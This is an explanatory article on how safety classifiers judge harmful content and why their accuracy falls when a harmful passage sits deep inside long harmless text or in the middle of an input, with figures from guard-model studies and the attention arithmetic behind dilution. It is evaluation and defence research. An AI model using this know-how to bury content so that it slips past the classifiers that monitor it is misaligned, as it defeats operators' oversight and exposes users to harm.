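# How the position of harmful content in an input affects safety classifiers

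## How a safety classifier reads an input

A safety classifier is a program that labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies that run AI assistants use these classifiers to screen users' messages and the assistant's replies. The label can depend on the text around the harmful words as well as the words themselves. For example, if a user asks only how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password, most classifiers will label the input unsafe. If the user pastes the same question at the end of a forty-page report on municipal drainage, the label should stay the same because the request hasn't changed, but sometimes the label changes.

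In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with fairly short additions. They attached five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and ran five language models as classifiers on the questions with and without the passages. The label changed in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across the models. On average, 72% of the changes were from a correct "unsafe" to a wrong "safe". The passages simultaneously made the input longer, made the question a smaller part of it and placed other text next to the question, so we can't tell from the number of changed labels alone which of these was the cause. Separating the causes requires some knowledge of how a classifier turns a text into a label.

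### Four kinds of system

The smallest systems are encoder classifiers, which turn a text into numbers instead of continuing it. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page describes two, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each takes a plain string and returns "benign" or "malicious". Malicious here means an attempt to override the assistant's instructions or safety training, which is narrower than harmful content in general. Each model reads at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes how this type of encoder can reach its label. The encoder produces one vector (a list of numbers) per token, a pooling step combines these into a single vector of fixed length, and a final layer converts that vector into probabilities for safe and unsafe.

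A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential one. It receives a single text containing a task description, a list of forbidden categories, the conversation and a request for a verdict. It returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the operator's policy. For responses, it also reports whether the assistant refused.

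A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the vectors that each layer of the model computes for every token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe returns one number per input. The language model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic, which the Google DeepMind team put at less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language-model classifier needs. Running a probe requires access to the model's internals.

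The last system is the assistant itself, which receives the conversation and may refuse to answer. A refusal resembles an "unsafe" label, but whether a model refuses does not always match whether it represents the request as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's internal vectors at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting markers that close the user's turn. The vectors of harmful instructions tended to cluster at the first position whether or not the model refused, while vectors at the second position clustered by whether it refused. The researchers then shifted the vectors of harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. A shift along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "no" to "yes", while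 a shift along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "no". An assistant can therefore comply with a request that its activations represent as harmful, so a missing refusal is weak evidence that the harmful content went undetected.

### From tokens to a verdict

All of these systems process text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can read at once. When an input is longer than that, the operator has to cut or split it, and the harmful passage may be in a part the classifier never receives.

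Within the window, tokens exchange information through attention. At each layer, a token computes a match score with every token available to it, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of the information those tokens carry. Each weight is the exponential of a token's match score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the tokens, so every extra token adds to the denominator and lowers the weight on the others. For example, if a harmful passage of 100 tokens is surrounded by harmless filler, and each harmful token draws ten times the weight of a filler token, the passage receives 53% of the attention (1,000/1,900) with 900 filler tokens and about 9% (1,000/10,900) with 9,900. Real models spread attention much less evenly than this.

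In BERT-type encoders such as Prompt Guard, each token can use the text both before and after it. In guard models built on text-generating models, each token can use only the text that came earlier. Only the last token therefore has access to the whole input, and the model computes its verdict there, as the next word. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) calls this the decision token. It is usually part of the guard model's own template and comes after the conversation and the request for a verdict.

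Attention mass is the share of a token's attention that goes to a given stretch of text. Chen and colleagues measured it for the decision token by averaging the attention weights over the heads (parallel attention calculations) in each layer, summing them within a stretch, and averaging the sums over layers. They divided the input into the harmful passage, the filler and the surrounding template, so the three masses sum to one. The measure misses information from the harmful passage that can reach the decision token indirectly, through other tokens that absorbed it at an earlier layer.

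At the decision token, the model gives every word or word-piece in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The logit margin is the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". If m is the margin and these are the only two options, the probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so a margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of −2 gives 12%. Implementations differ. Llama Guard's score comes from the probability of its first output token. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a model that answers "Yes" or "No" to whether there is a risk, and whose score is calculated by adding up the probabilities of each answer's spelling variants among the most likely tokens.

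A threshold converts the score into a label, and the choice of threshold is a policy decision. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safeguard for prompts in Bangla, has one setting that refuses at an unsafe score of 0.43 and another that refuses at 0.35 to catch more. Only the second refuses a prompt that scores 0.40. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) started from a tolerable refusal rate and set the thresholds of Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Outsiders cannot always learn the threshold. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, but *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that it does not disclose the score at which the flag switches.

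Thresholds matter for any study of placement because the label doesn't show how much the margin changed. If moving a harmful passage from the start of a document to its middle lowers the margin from 6 to 1, a guard model with its threshold at 0 still returns "unsafe". A drop from 0.5 to −0.5 is only a fifth as large, but it changes the label to "safe".

Some guards return many scores. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard and the guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) both score each token while the assistant is still writing. These guards need a rule for turning the scores into one decision. The HaloGuard developers accepted only rules that can flag a harmful response of one to three tokens, because a rule that requires a long run of high scores will always miss harmful responses shorter than that run. Few of the responses in their benchmarks are that short, so missing them would barely have affected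 the results.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can go wrong by passing harmful text or by flagging harmless text. The table gives invented results for 1,000 inputs.

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful inputs | 160 | 40 | unsafe recall 80%, miss rate 20% |
| 800 harmless inputs | 24 | 776 | false alarm rate 3% |

Unsafe recall is the percentage of harmful inputs that the classifier labels unsafe. The miss rate is the percentage of harmful inputs that it labels safe, so the two sum to 100%. The false alarm rate is the percentage of harmless inputs that it labels unsafe. Overall accuracy here is 93.6%, even though the classifier misses one harmful input in five. Many papers report F1, which combines unsafe recall with precision, the fraction of "unsafe" labels that are correct. Precision in the table is 160 out of 184, or 87%, and F1 is 0.83.

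Neither error rate means much without the other. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode that counts "controversial" as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe. Chen and colleagues tested its 8-billion-parameter generative version on the same 256-word inputs in both modes. Unsafe recall was 87.9% in strict mode and 56.5% in loose mode, while the false alarm rate was 15.3% in strict mode and 3.6% in loose mode.

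A guard model's output can also contain neither label. Chen and colleagues counted every such output as an error. For the guard model WildGuard, these outputs made up 39.7% of the total at 32,768 words, so part of its apparent false alarm rate at that length comes from failing to answer in the required format. The flip rate that She and colleagues used measures how often the label changes between two versions of an input, regardless of which label was right, so a classifier that always gives both versions the same wrong label gets a perfect score.

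### Position, length, share and role

When an input contains a harmful passage along with other text, four properties can affect the classifier's label. Absolute position is the number of tokens before the passage. Total length is the number of tokens in the input. Share is the fraction of the input's tokens or words that belong to the passage. Role is the part of the conversation where the passage appears, such as the user's turn, a retrieved document or the assistant's reply.

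The first three are easy to confuse because they tend to change together. For example, a 100-token harmful passage might come after 900 harmless tokens in one input and after 9,900 in another.

| Harmless tokens before the passage | Passage starts at token | Total length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 901 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 9,901 | 10,000 | 1% |

A classifier might label the first input unsafe and the second safe for at least three reasons. It may handle late positions badly, it may handle long inputs badly wherever the harm sits, or it may miss the passage because the passage makes up a small share of the input, an effect researchers call dilution. A classifier with a window of 4,096 tokens that keeps only the beginning of a text would also give these labels, because it would never receive the passage. Moving the passage to the front of the second input would test the effect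 of position, since the input's length and the passage's share of it would stay the same.

"Position" is ambiguous in this example. The passage moved by 9,000 tokens relative to the start of the input, but its distance from the end, where a guard model has its decision token, did not change. Chen and colleagues measure position as the percentage of the filler that comes before the passage, which is 100% for both inputs.

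The role of a passage, such as user prompt or assistant reply, cannot be measured in tokens. Microsoft runs separate checks for attacks in a user's prompt and for instructions hidden in documents, emails or web pages. It scans user input for both, and tool results only for hidden instructions. The same classifier can also behave differently from role to role. In experiments by She and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five models when judging user prompts, with labels that changed in 24% of cases, but the most stable of the three Llama Guards when judging assistant replies. Role and position also often change together. Because a reply always follows its prompt, an experimenter who moves a harmful passage from the user's turn into the reply changes both.

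### Judging a prompt and judging a response

Judging whether a prompt asks for something harmful is a different task from judging whether a response provides it. Inan and colleagues say they were, to their knowledge, the first to separate the two tasks, which they did by changing the wording of the instruction to a single model. For the current version of that model, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page specifies that the input must leave out the response when the model judges a prompt, but must include the prompt when it judges a response, because the prompt supplies context. *PGuard* (2026) also calibrates separate thresholds for prompts and responses.

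A prompt and the response to it often get different safety labels. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models answer about 6,000 prompts, which gave 41,944 pairs of prompt and response. The two labels matched in only 50.46% of pairs. About half the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, and most of the mismatches were malicious prompts that received a safe answer. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since in two of the four prompt collections "malicious" meant an attempt to inject instructions, not a request for something harmful. Still, the response clearly carried information that the prompt lacked. The share of interactions flagged by WildGuard, without further training, that were harmful rose from 6% when it was given only the prompt to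 50% when it was given the response too.

When a classifier reads the prompt and the reply together, harmful content in the prompt can change its verdict on a reply that contains none. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) describes a test in which a single space replaced the assistant's reply. Guard models of the Llama Guard family were more likely to label this empty reply unsafe when the prompt was unsafe.

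Cunningham and colleagues still found the context useful. They compared a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies in isolation, with a single classifier that read each reply alongside its prompt. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the single classifier, about half the rate. The second rate is uncertain because it is based on only two vulnerabilities. The single classifier also used a larger model to judge replies, so the added context may not explain the whole difference.

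The position of harmful content in a reply can be counted from the start of the reply or from the start of the classifier's whole input, so the starting point needs to be stated. HaloGuard 2.0 reads the prompt but scores only the tokens of the response, and its developers define the onset of harm as the first character of the earliest span that makes the response unsafe. If a user submits a 10,000-token document and the assistant's answer turns harmful at its fifth token, the harm starts five tokens into the answer but more than 10,000 tokens into the guard model's input.

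## Harmful text as a small share of a long input

Developers train and test guard models mostly on short texts. In the 17 public test collections that Chen and colleagues used for *LongGuard* (August 2026), average prompt length ranges from 8 to 182 words. The documents and chats that deployed guards judge can run to tens of thousands of words, and harmful content may be a tiny part of them. Chen's team placed labeled passages from these collections in increasingly long harmless text and checked whether guard models still gave the right label.

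The harmless text came from English Wikipedia. The researchers sampled 500,000 articles, cut them into pieces of up to 2,048 characters, and ran a set of guard models on every piece, once as a prompt and once as a response. They discarded any piece that at least one guard flagged. The remaining filler is unlikely to trigger an "unsafe" label, but it is also blander than many real documents, so an operator might see more false alarms than the researchers did. From this filler they built inputs of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. Of the 30,400 inputs, 17,600 contain a harmful passage and 12,800 contain a harmless one. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of the shortest inputs and 0.3% of the longest.

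### Detection from 256 to 32,768 words

The study covers 13 guard models, two of them in both strict and loose modes, for a total of 15 configurations. The table shows unsafe recall, in percent, for six of these and the mean of all 15.

| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
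| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, generative, strict | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 |

Mean unsafe recall fell by 50 points, or about 7 points for each doubling of input length. It had already dropped 12 points by 1,024 words, which is about two printed pages.

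Detection falls much more for some guards than for others as inputs get longer. WildGuard caught 86% of the harmful passages in the shortest inputs and 0.1% in the longest, with most of the loss between 1,024 and 4,096 words. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 84% to 69%. It is the largest guard in the study, with 20 billion parameters, and it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Reasoning alone can't account for its stability, because two other guards that reason first declined more: GuardReasoner fell from 88% to 45%, and NemotronReasoning from 77% to 15%. The study doesn't test whether size, training data or something else made the difference. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) found that frontier models used as classifiers also miss more as inputs grow.

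In Chen and colleagues' table, mean unsafe recall falls with every increase in input length, but recall sometimes rises in individual configurations, contrary to their statement that it declines monotonically in all 15. NemotronGuard V2's recall was lowest at 4,096 words or soon after and had risen 8 points by 32,768. Recall for NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4 also rose slightly between the last two lengths in the table.

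Mean safe recall, the percentage of harmless inputs that a guard labels safe, rose slightly from 86.7% to 88.0%. (The paper's text reports a fall of 1.3 points, but the columns of its table average to a rise of that size.) Safe recall fell in four configurations, all of which often gave neither label on the longest inputs. It rose in the other 11, where the guards became more likely to answer "safe" whatever the input contained.

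On longer inputs, the strict mode of Qwen3Guard's streaming model seems to get worse at distinguishing harmful text from harmless text, in addition to drifting towards "safe". At 256 words, it flagged 85% of harmful inputs and 22% of harmless ones. At 32,768 words, it flagged 18% and 5%. If the scores of harmful and harmless inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves shrank from 1.8 standard deviations to 0.8. An operator could offset the drift by lowering the threshold for long inputs, which would catch some of the missed passages, but the false alarm rate would be much higher than at 256 words for the same recall.

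### Separating share from length

Doubling the length of these inputs also halves the harmful passage's share of the text. To separate the effects of length and share, the researchers built a second set of 8,800 inputs with copies of the harmful passage in place of the filler, so the share stays near 100% as the length grows.

| Rest of the input | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At 32,768 words | Change |
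|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

The filler row is slightly higher than the means above because it leaves out the two loose modes. The increase in length led to a loss of 18 points with copies and 51 points with filler, so about 33 points of the loss appear only when harmless text surrounds the passage. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause and length a smaller one.

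The comparison supports that conclusion less firmly than it appears to, because some of the 33-point difference may be due to the passage's position. Copying the passage puts harmful text at every position in the input, including right before the guard's verdict, so the control removes any effect of position along with the dilution. Position did matter in the filler inputs, where recall was lowest for passages in the middle.

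Three hundred copies of the same request are also an unusual input. The repetition might make a guard more confident because the same evidence appears many times, or it might produce erratic output because nothing in the training data looks like it. The 18 points could therefore overstate or understate the effect of length on ordinary text.

Some of the longest inputs may also exceed a model's context window. WildGuard is built on Mistral 7B v0.3, which has a window of about 32,000 tokens, and 32,768 English words usually come to more than 40,000 tokens. This limit could cause part of the apparent length effect for the longest inputs. But it explains little of WildGuard's drop in recall, because recall was already down to 14% at 4,096 words, which fit easily in the window.

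Keeping the input length fixed tests the effect of harmful text's share of the input more directly. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, using three general-purpose language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They put sentences from datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments in a numbered list and asked the model for the numbers of the harmful ones. This is harder than giving one label to the whole input, because the model has to locate each harmful sentence. They repeated every setting 128 times with different sentences.

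In their prevalence experiment, they kept the list at a fixed length between 600 and 6,000 tokens and raised the fraction of harmful sentences from 5% to 50%. Both recall and precision improved as the fraction rose. The gain in precision is partly arithmetic, because a list with fewer harmless sentences offers fewer chances for a false alarm. Recall doesn't rise automatically in this way, so its improvement is good evidence that the share of harmful text matters even when length doesn't change. The pattern also held at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens for the two models with larger context windows.

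Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, was highest when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful. Above that share, it levelled off or declined because the models wrongly flagged more of the harmless sentences.

For the dilution experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser fixed the number of harmful sentences at between 10 and 100 and added harmless ones to make lists of up to 200 sentences. Recall and precision both fell for all three models. As with the Wikipedia inputs, the lists got longer as the harmful share fell, but they are much shorter than those inputs and at least 5% of their sentences are harmful. Dilution can evidently affect the models even when the harmful text isn't a tiny part of a very long input.

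In their tests, Llama 3 flagged 71% of the sentences in the hate-speech dataset when it judged them one at a time, although only 38% were hateful, and it caught 89% of the hateful ones. When it judged sentences in a list, it flagged close to the true fraction, but often flagged the wrong sentences. Some of the recall that models lose as they drift towards "safe" in longer inputs may therefore have come from flagging too much in short ones.

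Length can also reduce accuracy without any dilution. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, gave models maths, coding and question-answering problems with extra tokens between the information and the question. In one version they masked the extra tokens, so that they took no attention and only increased the distance between the information and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B still fell by 20 to 50 points, depending on the task, and that of Mistral 7B v0.3 fell by 8 to 34.

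These two models are relevant because Llama Guard 3 and NemotronGuard V2 and V3 are built on Llama 3.1 8B, and WildGuard is built on the Mistral model. Solving a maths problem takes more steps than recognising a harmful request, so the loss may be a different size in guards. Still, the masking result makes it plausible that length itself causes much of the 18-point fall with repeated passages.

### Why more filler means less attention

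The formula for attention shows how dilution can arise. Take one attention head at the decision token. Suppose the input contains m harmful tokens and n filler tokens, and leave the template aside. Only differences between match scores affect the weights, so let every filler token have a score of 0 and every harmful token a score of d, the passage's score advantage. In softmax, the function that turns match scores into attention weights, a filler token then contributes e⁰ = 1 to the sum of exponentials and a harmful token contributes eᵈ, so the attention mass on the passage is

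A = m·eᵈ / (m·eᵈ + n).

With m = 50 and d = 3, the passage contributes 50 × 20.1, or about 1,004. At n = 200, its attention mass is 1,004/1,204 = 0.83. At n = 32,000, it is 1,004/33,004 = 0.03. The table shows how strongly the attention mass depends on the score advantage.

| Score advantage d | 200 filler tokens | 2,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
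| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Setting A to one half and solving for d gives d = ln(n/m). A 50-token passage needs an advantage of 1.4 to receive half the attention when there are 200 filler tokens, and 6.5 when there are 32,000. Each doubling of the filler adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to the required advantage. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the corresponding result for a single relevant token among N, which needs an advantage of about ln N. If a head's advantage stays constant, the passage's share of attention therefore falls toward zero as filler is added, however large the advantage is.

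Real filler tokens vary in score, which further reduces the attention on the harmful passage because a few high-scoring tokens add far more to the denominator than many low-scoring ones take away. If the filler scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, their average exponential is e² times what it would be with no variation. This has the same effect as cutting the passage's advantage by 2. In the example with 32,000 filler tokens, the passage's attention mass drops from 0.03 to 0.004.

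Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, proved that if k filler tokens have attention scores within Δ of a target token's score, the target gets at most 1/(1 + k·e^(−Δ)) of the attention. If 1% of 32,000 filler tokens, or 320, score within 2 of the target, the target gets at most about 2% of the attention, even if the rest of the filler gets none. The content of the filler can therefore matter as much as its amount.

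The same paper gives a reason why guards that reason before answering can fail too. Each reasoning token gets information from the input through the same kind of attention. Within one attention layer, the attention a token gives the passage limits the fraction of the passage's signal it can pick up. Generating more reasoning tokens doesn't help if none of them attends much to the passage. In tests, Qwen3 models had to find a single bug in a growing body of code or a single error in a growing transaction log. Extra reasoning helped on short inputs but made little difference on long ones.

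### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues checked whether this happens inside six guard models. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the decision token's attention mass on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while its mass on the filler rose. When copies of the passage replaced the filler, the mass on harmful text was higher at the longest input length than at the shortest.

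A factor of 3 to 5 is a much smaller drop than the formula predicts for a fixed score advantage. The passage's share of the words fell by a factor of 128, and in the example with d = 3 the attention mass falls by a factor of 27. *LaPA²* (2025) does report the steeper pattern in a different setting, where attention on a fixed prefix falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length as a model writes a long text.

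The fall is probably gentler because the measured mass is an average over many heads, a few of which have a large score advantage. The 5% of heads that attend most to the passage supply between 28% and 52% of the attention it receives, depending on the guard. Filler barely reduces the attention that a head with d = 9 gives the passage, so such a head keeps the average up after attention from the others has dropped.

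The logit margin, the second step in the chain, shrank on average for harmful inputs in all six guards as the filler grew. In several guards, much of the distribution crossed zero, where the label flips to "safe". With repeated passages, the margin mostly held steady or rose a little. The paper treats this as matching the recall results, but recall in the repetition control fell by 18 points across the larger group of guards. Either that fall occurred mostly in guards outside these six, or something other than the margin caused it.

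To test whether the steps vary together, the researchers took the average attention mass, average margin and unsafe recall for each of the six guards at each of the eight lengths, giving 48 data points. All three quantities decline with length, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. A partial correlation corrects for this by fitting each quantity to a straight line in the logarithm of length, subtracting the fit, and correlating what is left.

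| Pair | Correlation | After removing length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and unsafe recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention mass and unsafe recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Margin and recall are linked almost by definition, because a positive margin means an "unsafe" label. The link between attention and margin is more informative, but the 48 points come from only six models. Controlling for length does not remove lasting differences between the models, so a guard that attends more to harmful passages and is also better trained in general would strengthen the correlation even if attention had no effect on the margin. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with the chain, not as proof of it.

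Interventions give stronger evidence because they change one step and measure what follows. In the first, the researchers took inputs of at least 8,192 words and masked the filler, leaving only the harmful passage and the template visible. Unsafe recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead showed the guards an equal amount of filler without the passage, recall fell to 24.0%, so shortening the input doesn't help unless the passage is what remains.

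The guards still labelled 24.0% of these inputs unsafe when the harmful passage was hidden, so some of the "unsafe" labels on the unmodified inputs may not reflect detection of the passage either. The 47.8% baseline is also higher than expected from the main results for the same six guards at these lengths, which makes the gain more reliable than the absolute levels.

The second intervention changed only attention. For each guard, the researchers looked for attention heads that give a harmful token much more attention than a filler token at every length. They kept the top 5%, most of which are between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers. They then multiplied the attention these heads give to the passage by 2, 4 or 8 and rescaled the weights to sum to one. Unsafe recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change to an equal number of random heads lowered recall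 by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

The chosen heads clearly contribute to detection, but 6.4 points is a modest part of the 22.5 that masking recovered. Masking affects every head and every token, including the tokens that relay information to the decision token. The decision token's attention in a few heads is evidently one of several routes by which that information reaches it.

### Sharpening the selected heads

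The amplification experiment can't run in a deployed guard because it requires knowing where the harmful passage is. Attention-head sharpening works without that knowledge. It divides the chosen heads' match scores by a temperature τ below 1 before the softmax, which makes the heads more selective by multiplying every score difference by 1/τ. At τ = 0.5, a score advantage of 3 becomes 6, and in the earlier example with 32,000 filler tokens, the passage's attention mass rises from 0.03 to 0.39. Sharpening requires no training, but the operator needs access to the model's internals.

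Sharpening shifts attention towards whatever already has the highest score. If a head scores a filler token above the harmful passage, the passage loses attention, so the method sharpens only heads that reliably score harmful text higher. Too low a temperature also hurts performance. When Chen and colleagues sharpened 10% of the heads at τ = 0.1, mean F1 on the shortest inputs fell from 0.83 to 0.79. At τ = 0.5, it rose from 0.83 to 0.84 on the shortest inputs and from 0.40 to 0.56 on the longest.

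For the full method, the researchers chose the temperature and the fraction of heads separately for each guard, each length, and for prompts and responses. They applied sharpening only when the ordinary guard had not already classified the input as unsafe. On held-out inputs, mean F1 for the six guards rose from 0.65 to 0.76. Across five test sets, some scored by F1 and some by unsafe recall, the average gain was 12.6 points. NemotronGuard V2 gained 28.1 points, and PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust, gained 1.3. Splitting the input into pieces produced a larger average gain but required more computation.

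The false alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 21.9% on the held-out inputs but fell on two sets of long responses, from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%. The procedure never overrides an "unsafe" verdict, so the rate probably fell because some of the original errors were outputs with neither label, which the second run replaced with "safe". With the second run, the procedure uses 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single pass.

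A fixed temperature delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. A 50-token harmful passage drops to half the attention at about 1,000 tokens of filler when d = 3 and at about 20,000 when d = 6, and its share keeps falling as filler is added. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) discusses SSMax, which multiplies the scores by s·ln N, where N is the number of tokens and s is a tuned constant. This changes the factor eᵈ to N raised to the power s·d. If s·d is at least 1, the passage's part of the sum grows at least as fast as the filler's, so its share of the attention no longer shrinks towards zero.

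*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a different remedy, replacing softmax with α-entmax, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If k tokens score high enough and the rest do not, each of the k keeps a weight of 1/k however long the input becomes.

In theory, longer inputs should need stronger sharpening, but in the guard experiments τ = 0.5 was the best temperature at every length, averaged over the six guards. Above 256 words, it worked best with 10% of the heads instead of 5%. Sharpening also makes heads attend more strongly to wrong tokens that score highly, and the risk of such tokens grows with the amount of filler.

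Training on long inputs might prevent some of the loss. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) describe an 8-billion-parameter guard trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. They tested it on 282 long inputs, such as incident reports and extended conversations, with harmful content at varying depths. The guard caught 96% of the unsafe inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones, far better than most guards in the Wikipedia tests did at similar lengths. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it caught 78% of the unsafe inputs.

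The developers built this test themselves and ran no other guard on it, so the inputs may be easier. They also didn't report results for the same harmful passages in short inputs, which would show how much the added length reduced recall.

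## Beginning, middle or end at the same length

Chen and colleagues tested position at a fixed length and share by putting the harmful passage in their Wikipedia inputs after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the filler. At 0%, the passage comes first in the user's prompt or the assistant's reply, and at 100% it comes last. These results are for the guard's label, and position can have a different effect on whether an assistant complies with a request.

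### Five positions in Wikipedia text

The researchers summarised the effect of position by subtracting the mean unsafe recall at the three inner positions from the mean at the two ends. For harmful prompts, this gap grew steadily from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at 16,384. For harmful responses, it grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points.

The gaps at 256 words are small partly because a 150-word passage can shift by only about 100 words in an input of that length, so the five positions are almost the same.

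In prompts, recall was about the same at the beginning and the end. In responses, it was highest at the beginning at every length, and no higher at the end than in the middle. The gap compares the middle with the average of the two ends, so it understates the advantage of the beginning in responses. If recall at the end equals recall in the middle, a gap of 17.9 points puts the beginning about 36 points ahead of both.

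The size of the dataset implies that each harmful passage appears at only one position for a given length, so the recall figures for different positions come from different passages. If the researchers divided the passages evenly, each figure comes from about 150 harmful prompts or 70 harmful responses. Chance could therefore explain a gap of a few points, but probably not one of 18 or 31.

Position also matters much more for some guards than for others. Chen and colleagues describe three groups of guards, based on results for inputs of 8,192 and 16,384 words.

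| Group | Guards | Unsafe recall by position |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in the middle | NemotronReasoning, GuardReasoner, YuFeng-XGuard | Ends ahead by 44, 38 and 38 points |
| Robust | GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, PolyGuard | Little difference |
| Failing everywhere | WildGuard, ShieldGemma | Near zero at every position |

The other six guards aren't in any of these groups. A small gap alone doesn't show that a guard is robust, because a guard that misses everything has no gap either. ShieldGemma probably fails because it is built on Gemma 2, whose context window of about 8,000 tokens is shorter than both input lengths. WildGuard's window is large enough for both, so it must fail for another reason.

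Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference between prompts and responses comes from the chat format. They propose that guards check both ends of a user's turn for instructions, but check mainly the start of a response for signs of harm. They didn't test this. Another untested possibility is that harmful content in a response is easier to recognise when it is close to the request it answers. Content at the end of a long response may be thousands of words away from that request.

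### "Lost in the middle"

In an earlier study of question answering, *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position. Most models did best when it came first or last, which gives a U-shaped curve of accuracy against position. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, could drop by more than 20% when the answer was in the middle. At worst, it was below the 56.1% that the model scored with no passages.

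Even in 2023, not every model had this weakness. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was almost perfect at looking up a random identifier at any position in a list of up to 300. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, did better only when the information was near the end, while the 13 and 70 billion versions had the U-shaped curve.

Later results vary too. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with the middle than with the beginning. But *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which used user histories of around 400,000 tokens or more, reports weaker performance in the middle for every configuration it tested.

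Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, found that some of this variation depends on how much of the context window the input fills. They tested six models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, placing a short relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of each input and adding irrelevant text until the input filled between 6% and 100% of the window. When the input filled no more than half the window, accuracy was lowest for text in the middle. In longer inputs, accuracy for text at the beginning fell to or below the level for the middle, while accuracy for text at the end held up. With a full window, models tended to be most accurate when the text was at the end and least accurate when it was at the beginning.

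### The end of the longest prompts

In Chen and colleagues' longest prompts, however, unsafe recall for passages at the very end fell from 55% at 16,384 words to 31% at 32,768. The gap between the ends and the middle, averaged over prompts and responses, shrank from 24.4 to 17.1 points.

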